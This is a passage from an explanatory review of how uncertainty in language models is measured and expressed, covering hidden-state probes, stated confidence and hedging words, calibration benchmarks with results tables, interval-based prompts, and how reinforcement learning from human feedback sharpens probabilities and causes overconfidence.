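Nobody can observe h*, so Bakman and colleagues guessed that three differences matter most: whether the model relies on the passage, whether it understands the passage, and whether it answers honestly. They used a few labelled examples to find a direction in the hidden states for each one, then combined the three readings into a score. Its prediction–rejection ratio was up to 13 points higher than those of other detectors trained on the same labelled data.

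The score takes little compute because it needs no extra samples. But one fixed set of instructions cannot supply every fact that the model never learned, so the ideal version lacks many of the same facts. The method is better for judging whether a model is using its passage properly than for judging what the model knows without one.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains several small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained a classifier on how widely the router spread its choices, how much the chosen experts' outputs differed, and other internal signals. The classifier had an AUROC of up to 0.91 for finding false answers and 0.76 for finding the false tokens within them.

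This resembles an ensemble inside one model, but only loosely. Training encourages experts to specialise, so they may differ for that reason and not because the evidence is thin. The labels came from another language model that marked false statements, so the scores do not show whether the classifier can tell missing knowledge from a question with several right answers. Fonseca and colleagues also note that detectors based on internal signals assign low uncertainty to falsehoods the model repeats from its training data. They reduced such cases by testing on questions about events after the model's training, where most wrong answers are invented.

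## Ask the model to state its uncertainty

A probe needs access to a model's hidden states, which the companies that sell the most capable models rarely provide. Asking the model takes only a prompt, and a written reply can express more than answer probabilities can. If someone asks a model how the fair coin and the joke-shop coin will land, its answers may split evenly between heads and tails for both coins. But it can also write "The odds are even" about the first coin and "I do not know the odds" about the second. Tomov and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it covers only scores calculated from the distribution of answers. A remark about the odds answers a different question, so it can differ between the coins even when the distribution of answers is the same.

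### What would make the statement true

A model produces "I do not know the odds" the same way it produces any other text, by drawing likely tokens. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), which argues for building a different kind of model, objects that a language model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. For example, people often write that nobody can know what is in a closed box, so a model may write this whatever it has learned about a particular box. The remark could still help a user, but it describes the question rather than what the model knows, and a model whose training data included the answer might write it too.

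Researchers can therefore compare the statement with the facts, which tests calibration, or with the model's own samples. A model that writes "probably Paris, possibly Lyon" should answer "Paris" most of the time and "Lyon" occasionally. But comparing with samples cannot confirm "I do not know the odds", since the samples may be the same for both coins. New evidence, such as one head, would distinguish the coins because it should change only the forecast for the joke-shop coin.

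*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2026 that looked inside models for the source of their stated confidence. In the first, the model computed a confidence signal while generating the answer, stored it at positions next to the answer and retrieved it when asked. The signal contained information that the token probabilities did not, which suggests that stated confidence is more than a stock phrase. In the second, Miao and Ungar found that the direction in the hidden states that tracks correctness is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence, so a model can have a good internal signal and still state a confidence that doesn't reflect it. The third identified circuits that raise stated confidence on wrong answers.

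### Stated percentages

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its accuracy on each type of question as the target. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) simply prompted models for a confidence figure. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) lists that work among studies that found stated confidence could be well calibrated. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that stated confidence was often too high, but less so in more capable models.

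The newest figures vary widely between tests. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Its calibration error is like expected calibration error, but uses the root mean square of the gaps in the bins instead of their average, which gives large gaps more weight. These are the results for four models released in 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
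|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 points |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 points |

A model that was right 46% of the time and stated 97% confidence on every question would have an error of 51 points. When the test first appeared, models typically had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Scale Labs' full leaderboard lists many more models than this table. Its most accurate model was right on 54.8% of questions and had an error of 39 points, and the lowest error for any model was 20 points.

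Scale Labs chose the questions in a way that makes models look more overconfident than they would on other questions. It kept a question only if several leading models got it wrong. Even a model that is right on 80% of the questions where it states 80% confidence will look badly overconfident if it is scored mainly on the ones it missed. Later models did not take part in the selection, but they probably share some of the earlier models' errors.

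Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did much better on questions that nobody had selected in this way. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions about physical situations, precise calculations, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that no model could look up. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25% gives 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875.

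Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best (lowest) scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Within the GPT-5 family, the scores were 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort.

The Brier score, where lower is better, depends on both how often a model is right and how well its stated confidence matches whether each answer is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its confidence varied usefully. The volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. Compared with these constant baselines, the volunteer's stated confidence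 improved the score by about half, and Gemini's by just over a quarter.

One question asked for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On questions like this, the better models mostly stated 25%, even though they guessed right more often than that. A forecaster should also state 25% for the suit of a card drawn from a well-shuffled pack. A percentage is a single probability, so it cannot distinguish ignorance of the kiosk's colour from the randomness of the card draw any better than token probabilities can.

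Calibration was similarly uneven in other tests. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. On the clean version of the test, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same version and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had average calibration errors of 12 or 13 points. The gaps in individual confidence bins were much larger, up to 50 points for GPT-5.2 and 75 for Gemini 3.1.

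Stated percentages are also coarse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3 32B used only eight different confidence values when it classified film reviews, and stated exactly 95% more than half of the time. An engineer who wants to check the least certain tenth of the answers cannot pick them out if most have the same figure.

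One remedy is to weight each possible confidence figure by its token probability. If a model would write "95" with a probability of 0.6, "85" with 0.3 and "60" with 0.1, the weighted figure is 88.5. The weighted figure ranked answers better than the written figure alone. Calculating it takes no extra samples, but it requires access to token probabilities.

### Whether a model can describe its own answers

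A sentence can list several possible answers and indicate which is most likely. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models can write such a sentence about their own sampling distributions. In the paper's example, a question about the main city of France, a faithful reply might give Paris a 75% chance and add that it could be Toulouse or Marseille.

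Their measure, SelfReflect, tests whether a summary is as informative as the samples it is supposed to describe:

1. Draw 50 answers from the model, and write or obtain a summary.
2. Draw a new answer and hide one word.
3. Ask a second model, the judge, to predict the hidden word after reading the 50 answers. Ask it again after it has read only the summary.
4. Measure the distance between the two predictions.
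5. Repeat this for every word of 50 new answers, leaving out common words such as "the", and average the distances.

The judge will give "Toulouse" too little probability if the summary mentions only Paris, and it will give too much probability to any city that the summary adds but the model never names. A perfect summary would leave the judge's predictions unchanged, so lower scores are better.

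Kirchhof and colleagues tested SelfReflect on summaries whose quality they knew. It scored a complete summary higher than one that left out some possibilities on 94.2% of questions. A language model asked to rate the summaries did so on 47.9%, close to chance. SelfReflect was less sensitive to relative likelihoods, scoring "most likely A, but possibly B" higher than a plain "A or B" on 74.4% of questions. Its rankings agreed with those of human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with one another.

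They then compared several ways of getting a summary from 16 open-weight models, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. This table shows five of the models, with scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Ordinary answer | Asked for all possibilities | Asked to reason first | Given 20 of its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 96 | 95 | 94 | 96 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
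| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |

When asked directly, most of the models described their own distributions no better than an ordinary answer did, and often worse. When given 20 samples to summarize, every model except the smallest improved on its ordinary answer. On one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 72B summarized samples slightly better than people given the same task, scoring 88 to their 90 (lower is better). Reasoning models followed the same pattern. QwQ 32B scored 96 with an ordinary answer, 105 when asked directly, and 90 when given samples.

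The ordinary answer is hard to beat because it is a perfect summary whenever the model gives the same answer every time. Qwen 2.5 72B did this on half of the questions. When it reasoned about the possibilities first, it listed several answers for 36% of all questions even though its samples contained only one.

That does not prove the lists were wrong. A model can give the same mistaken answer every time, and a hedge would then be more accurate than the samples. The true answer appeared in 71.3% of the ordinary answers, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning and 76.0% of the summaries based on samples. Part of the increase may come from length, because the summaries written after reasoning were about three times as long as the ordinary answers. Kirchhof and colleagues say they measure agreement with the model's own distribution, not with the truth.

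Summarizing samples is a workable method for an engineer. With 20 samples, it took 4.5 seconds instead of 1.6. But the model is describing text it has just read, as it could describe any other model's answers. The summary also cannot distinguish between cases whose samples look the same. "Heads or tails, about equally often" accurately summarizes the samples for both the fair coin and the joke-shop coin.

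In a similar test, models' hedges barely matched their samples. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, call a hedge faithful if its usual meaning matches the share of the model's samples that do not contradict the claim. "Possible" fits a share of about half, and "very likely" fits 80% to 90%. Their score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0.5 when the hedges are unrelated to the samples. Three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53 with an ordinary prompt, and only 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. Fine-tuning raised their scores considerably.

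One example shows that a hedge may be uninformative. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, OLMo 2 13B named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When the prompt also asked for uncertainty, it named John Henderson "according to IMDb" and added that it could not be certain. A reader who saw only the hedged answer could not tell that the model would have named someone else without the request for uncertainty.

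### Ask for prices and intervals

A forecast can include a second number that shows how firm the stated probability is. Dai and colleagues trained a small model that reads a question about a future event and a larger model's stated probability, then produces a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible probabilities. Two such distributions can have the same mean of 60% but standard deviations of 7 and 20 points. The small model learned the appropriate spread from how much human forecasters disagreed and how much market prices moved. This spread predicted forecasting errors better than stated confidence did. But the spread reflects what the small model learned about the question, since the small model has no access to the larger model's internal state.

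*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) instead asks the model itself for lower and upper probabilities. It uses separate prompts for variety in the answers and for missing knowledge.

The prompt for variety is based on de Finetti's account of probability as a betting price. For each answer in a list of possible answers, the model states the most it would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if that answer is right. The prompt tells the model to consider different readings of the question. The prices must add up to exactly $1, and a program prompts the model again if they don't. The score is the entropy of the prices.

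In their example, the question is which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, and the options are England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India. England and Wales, both in the United Kingdom, hosted it together. A model might price tickets on these answers at $0.45, $0.15, $0.40 and $0, which gives an entropy of 1.01 nats.

These are not quite betting prices, which could add up to more than $1. If the tickets on England and the United Kingdom would both pay, someone who knew this would pay nearly $1 for each. The prompt allows several right answers but requires the prices to total $1. These instructions make sense only if a single reference answer wins, in which case each price estimates the probability that the question's author had that answer in mind.

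The prompt for missing knowledge has the model give two probabilities for each answer. The lower probability is the smallest chance of being right that the model rates as plausible, and the upper probability is the largest that it rates as defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1 across all answers.

For a single answer, the score is the width of its interval. For a whole list of answers, the aim is to find the group of answers whose combined probability is least settled. That means checking every possible group, and the number of groups doubles with each extra answer. Yang and colleagues therefore use a simple upper limit:

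score = 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

If three answers have lower probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The limit holds because a group's probability is at least the sum of its members' lower probabilities, and at most 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities outside the group. These two bounds always differ by 1 minus the sum of all the lower probabilities. Both sides of the fair coin have a lower probability of 0.5, so the score is 0, while both sides of the joke-shop coin have a lower probability of 0, so the score is 1. The two-number format can therefore distinguish the two coins, which a single percentage cannot do.

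This formula does not use the upper probabilities, and the program does not check them. Suppose a model reports intervals of 0.3 to 0.35, 0.3 to 0.35 and 0.1 to 0.15 for the only three possible answers. The upper probabilities add up to only 0.85, so no probability distribution fits the intervals, but the program accepts the report and scores it 0.3.

Yang and colleagues also tried two variants. In the first, they asked a model for ordinary probabilities five times, or asked several models once each, and used the lowest and highest figures as the interval. In the second, they asked how possible each answer was, without requiring the figures to add up to a particular total, and divided the second-highest figure by the highest. If one answer is fully possible (1.0) and the next-highest gets 0.4, the score is 0.4.

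#### The letter-shifting task

To test whether the two kinds of score respond to different things, Yang and colleagues designed a task that let them control each kind of uncertainty. GPT-5 mini saw examples of words before and after a hidden transformation, and had to transform a new word. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Finally, a program changed each letter to lower case with some probability, which added unpredictable variation. The grading ignored case.

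They first gave the model 80 examples and raised the probability of a lower-case letter from 0 to 0.5. The entropy of the betting prices and the uncertainty from an ordinary stated percentage both rose roughly in line with that probability. The interval score stayed almost flat. The variant based on repeated probabilities also stayed flat, while the one based on possibility was somewhat sensitive to the noise.

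They then fixed the probability of a lower-case letter at 0.25 and varied the number of examples up to 80. The model made fewer errors as it saw more examples, and its intervals narrowed at about the same rate. The uncertainty from the ordinary percentage stayed high.

The intervals narrow as the model sees more examples, as they should if it is honestly reporting what it doesn't know. Neither token probabilities nor a single percentage would show this pattern. But a model that has read about statistics can also write a narrower interval whenever it sees more data, whether or not it has worked out the rule. Because errors also fall as examples accumulate, both explanations fit the result. Repeating a single example 80 times would help to separate them. The prompt would be as long as one with 80 different examples, but the model would have no more to learn from than after one example, so an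 honest interval should stay wide.

#### Real questions

Yang and colleagues tested real questions from three datasets, using 200 from each. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and from MAQA and AmbigQA they used only questions that have one right answer. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers. For "top four", the model gives four answers with a probability for each, and the score is the probability of the best one. "Sample agreement" is the share of five samples that give the answer.

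| Method | GPT-5: MMLU-Pro | GPT-5: MAQA | GPT-5: AmbigQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MMLU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro: MAQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro: AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample agreement | 0.765 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.648 | 0.558 |
| Plain percentage | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Top four | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Interval | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
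| Repeated probabilities | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

With GPT-5, the interval and the plain percentage are nearly tied. The interval is ahead by 0.003 and 0.013 on two datasets and behind by 0.004 on the third, and 200 questions are too few to settle differences that small. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval leads by 0.04 to 0.05, although asking for four answers closes much of the gap on MMLU-Pro. Most clearly, every method that asked for figures beat sample agreement in all six columns, so an engineer who has been counting samples from a capable model may do better by asking the model to state its uncertainty.

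These questions all have one right answer, so they don't test whether the interval distinguishes missing knowledge from a question having several right answers. Yang and colleagues tested this on questions with more than one right answer. The betting prompt was better than semantic entropy and clarification ensembling at detecting ambiguous questions. On AmbigQA, multiplying the betting score by the interval score detected wrong answers better than any existing method they tested. The interval score also had the strongest correlation with Tomov and colleagues' measure of error, the divergence from how often Wikipedia mentions each answer. Yang and colleagues' prompts cost less than half as much to run as clarification ensembling.

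It is not clear how much of this comes from the theory behind the prompts. The betting prompt tells the model to check for unclear names, ambiguous events and more than one correct answer, whereas a plain request for a percentage does not. A fair comparison would add the same instructions to the plain request.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the intervals fit the model's choices. On AmbigQA, the answer the model chose usually had the highest lower probability, as the maximin rule requires, and less often had the highest upper probability or the highest ordinary probability. This is some evidence that the intervals reflect how the model chooses, but the model may also give an answer a high lower probability simply because it has already chosen it.

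A more basic difficulty is that the model samples each interval as text. If asked twice, it may answer "0.3 to 0.6" and then "0.4 to 0.8", so there is also a distribution over intervals, which the written interval does not report. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model's reports are roughly rational, that this assumption cannot be fully verified, and that the model must interpret the prompt correctly. They add that a model that does not recognise the alternative answers cannot report the ambiguity. For example, someone who is wrongly certain that the joke-shop coin is fair will sincerely give the interval 0.5 to 0.5.

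### What people and models mean by "likely"

Most users see a hedge rather than an interval, so they need to know what the hedge means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 probability expressions, and compared the results with a review of 20 studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

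For the other expressions, the models' numbers were generally higher than people's. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, though people themselves disagree about this word, with some reading it as close to 0 and others as close to 50. The models also gave higher numbers to "unlikely" and "improbable". If a model uses "unlikely" for a side effect to which it gives a 25% chance, a patient who takes the word to mean 15% will underestimate the risk. Petridis and colleagues found weak evidence that the difference is greater for negative words than for positive ones, which they treat only as a suggestion.

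They also tested whether each model is consistent with itself. They gave the model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a new conversation what number the word stands for. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
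| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |

The hedges of small models may reveal very little about their uncertainty. When asked to explain its answer, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave the word "impossible" a probability of 50%, and once 90%.

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-4o's hedged answers to science questions and gave each hedging phrase the value that best predicted whether the answers were right. For a phrase that always appears alone, this is roughly the share of those answers that were right. The results seem to show a far larger gap between people and GPT-4o, with values of 0.853 and 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.920 and 0.677 for "almost certain". But the GPT-4o figures do not show how the model interprets the phrases, because a model can interpret "very likely" much as people do and still attach it to answers that are mostly wrong.

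The individual values also need caution. "Can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have a value of 0.355, while "likely" has 0. Values like these probably rest on very few answers. There is stronger evidence that fitted values work better than human readings of the same phrases. On school mathematics, reading GPT-4o's hedges as people do gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than guessing, and using fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model's answers also worked fairly well for other models, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72 on the science questions.

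When a model states its confidence as a number, readers don't have to agree on what a hedge like "probably" means, but the number can still be wrong. Anyone who has to use hedges can take answers already checked for correctness, calculate the share that were right for each hedge, and replace the hedge with that share.

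## Check what post-training has done to the probabilities

Replacing hedges with observed frequencies corrects for a model's choice of words, but its token probabilities and samples need a separate check because training changes what they mean. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then shape its behaviour in post-training, usually in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the prediction training on example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes those that earn high rewards more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

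### Predicting and acting

Suppose a bag holds joke-shop coins, of which 60% have two heads and 40% have two tails. For each coin, a model has to name the face without seeing it. Let p be the probability that it answers "heads". Training on prediction minimizes the average loss

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.6. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer maximizes the average reward

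0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p,

which is highest at p = 1. A model that answers "heads" 60% of the time earns 0.52 points per coin, and one that always answers "heads" earns 0.60. Always answering "heads" would also be best if 51% of the coins had two heads, or 99%. After perfect training, the model's samples would look the same for all three bags, so they would no longer show how likely heads is.

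*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes maximizing expected reward as treating a generative model like a policy. A policy only has to choose the best action, while a generative model should reproduce a whole distribution of texts. The best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on several texts if they tie. This follows from maximizing expected reward, so a more accurate reward or a more thorough search would not prevent it.

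Concentrating probability may even help a model write long answers. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can write a coherent long answer only if it can predict what it will write later. They compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions trained by RLHF. When the RLHF models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human-written text, the RLHF models were about as uncertain as the base models, and their predictions were worse, even after further training on similar text. A high token probability in a chatbot's answer may therefore mean only that training has narrowed what the model writes.

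### How much a reward sharpens the distribution

In RLHF, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the new one, r(y) for the reward and β for the weight of the penalty. Training then maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the new model to the original. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to one, add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

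r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π(a)/π(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Suppose the original model assigns probability 0.60 to a and 0.40 to b, so the odds of a over b are 1.5. If the reward for a is 1 higher than for b and the penalty weight β is 0.5, the odds rise to 1.5 × e² = 11.1, and the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.08. The table shows the new probability of a for other penalty weights.

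| Penalty weight β | Reward favours a by 1 | Reward favours b by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.999 | Below 0.001 |

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. If the reward reflects which answer is true, the new confidence may be justified. But under the formula, a reward for pleasant style also counts as evidence. The formula can also count the same belief twice. In the bag of coins, "heads" earns 0.6 points on average and "tails" 0.4, a gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds again rise by a factor of e², and the probability of "heads" goes from 0.60 to 0.92, although the model has learned nothing new about any coin.

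If two answers earn the same reward, their relative odds do not change. A model that names heat, fuel and oxygen equally often as components of the fire triangle could therefore keep doing so. But a reward model will rarely give three right answers the same score, and with β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring answer by 148. This may be one reason Tomov and colleagues found that post-trained models' answers to such questions varied so little.

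*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, so developers have to tune its weight carefully. The paper's method instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. For the bag of coins, the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.4.

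### The first measurements, and why a temperature change helped

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known with two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The plots compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D with how often those options were right. The expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase, because both versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams.

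A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues had found the same loss of calibration in an Anthropic model trained by RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

Under the formula for RLHF, such a repair can work if the reward rises in proportion to the original model's log-probabilities, so that r(y) = c ln π₀(y). The new probabilities are then proportional to π₀(y) raised to the power 1 + c/β, which is the same as lowering the temperature. Sampling at a temperature of 1 + c/β reverses this exactly, so a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to c/β = 1.5. Kadavath and colleagues mention another result that fits this account, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on a test of gender bias.

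Raising the temperature cannot restore the original probabilities when the reward favours an answer to which the original model gave a lower probability. In the last column of the table, where β is 0.5, the probability of a falls from 0.60 to 0.17. A higher temperature can bring it close to 0.50 but never above. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

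A single temperature may also not suit every part of a text. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns to predict a separate temperature for each token. On three tests, it improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% or more compared with earlier methods.

### Reward models score confident wording higher

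RLHF also affects the confidence a model states in words. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after training on human preferences. On a test of common sense, the earlier versions stated a range of confidence scores, while the later ones mostly stayed near the top of the scale.

To find out why, the researchers took pairs of answers in which people had chosen one and rejected the other. They made two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer had a low one, the reward models rated the rejected answer higher much more often than they had without the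 scores.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a similar bias in another reward model. That model's average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. If those averages were the rewards in training and β were 1, the odds of a plain statement over a hedged one would rise by a factor of about 360. In the same paper's tests, models sampled at the highest available temperature still produced emphatic phrases more often than hedges.

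Leng and colleagues tested two remedies with PPO, a common algorithm for reinforcement learning. One retrains the reward model to give a chosen answer a higher score when its stated confidence is high, and a rejected answer a higher score when its stated confidence is low. The other leaves the reward model alone and adds this amount to the reward:

2 × (reward − recent average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5).

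An answer that states 90% confidence gains 0.8 points if it scores 1 point above the recent average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, retraining the reward model lowered calibration error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with ordinary PPO. Because neither remedy uses checked answers, both tie a model's confidence to what people prefer, which helps only to the extent that people prefer true answers.

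### Why base models are calibrated about meanings

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to answers that a model can word in many ways, which the plots for GPT-4 and the tests of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model do not show. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, as in semantic entropy. The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where the largest group has 70% of the answers, that group is right 70% of the time.

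Pretraining scores a model on tokens, not meanings, so this kind of calibration needs an explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues base theirs on the loss that pretraining minimizes. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by 0.02 nats per question if it lowered the probability of its top answer to 60% whenever its confidence is 70%. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

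They then assume that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theory supports this assumption but does not prove it for large language models.

The remaining question is whether the adjustment is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, a model has to change the probabilities from the first token on, before it has written "Paris". This requires estimating at every step how likely the answer is to end up meaning "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if those estimates are available, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. The adjustment doesn't require the right answer, only an estimate of which answer the model is likely to give.

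This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained by reinforcement learning need not be, because the argument for calibration depends on the prediction loss. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, can also break calibration, because the model often cannot predict its conclusion before it has done the reasoning.

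The researchers ran more than 650 tests on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The tests used trivia questions from TriviaQA, harder factual questions from SimpleQA, and problems from two mathematics datasets. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after chain-of-thought reasoning.

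Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. Some had fewer than a billion parameters, and calibration did not improve with size. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

With chain-of-thought, the base models were underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach many different wrong ones, semantic confidence is only 60%, but the largest group is right. This was the usual pattern on school mathematics, where the largest group was right almost every time. Post-trained models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on the harder problems. Base models were calibrated on the same problems when they had to answer immediately, so the subject did not cause the miscalibration.

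Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained small adapters on five sizes of Qwen 2.5 to give the model's eventual answer immediately after the question. The more closely an adapter matched the model's own distribution of answers, the lower the model's calibration error tended to be. An engineer could use this test to predict, without knowing any correct answers, whether a base model will be calibrated.

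The evidence for the claim about base models is strong, even though parts of the theory are conjecture. The prediction about reinforcement learning is weaker, since the theory gives no reason to expect calibration but does not rule it out. The guarantee applies only to questions like those in the training data, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It also covers only the share of the largest group, so the rest of the distribution, which also affects semantic entropy, may be wrong.

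### Which kinds of post-training do the damage

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, which labels each part of the text as the user's or the assistant's. The table gives the expected calibration error of answer probabilities on MMLU.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
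|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
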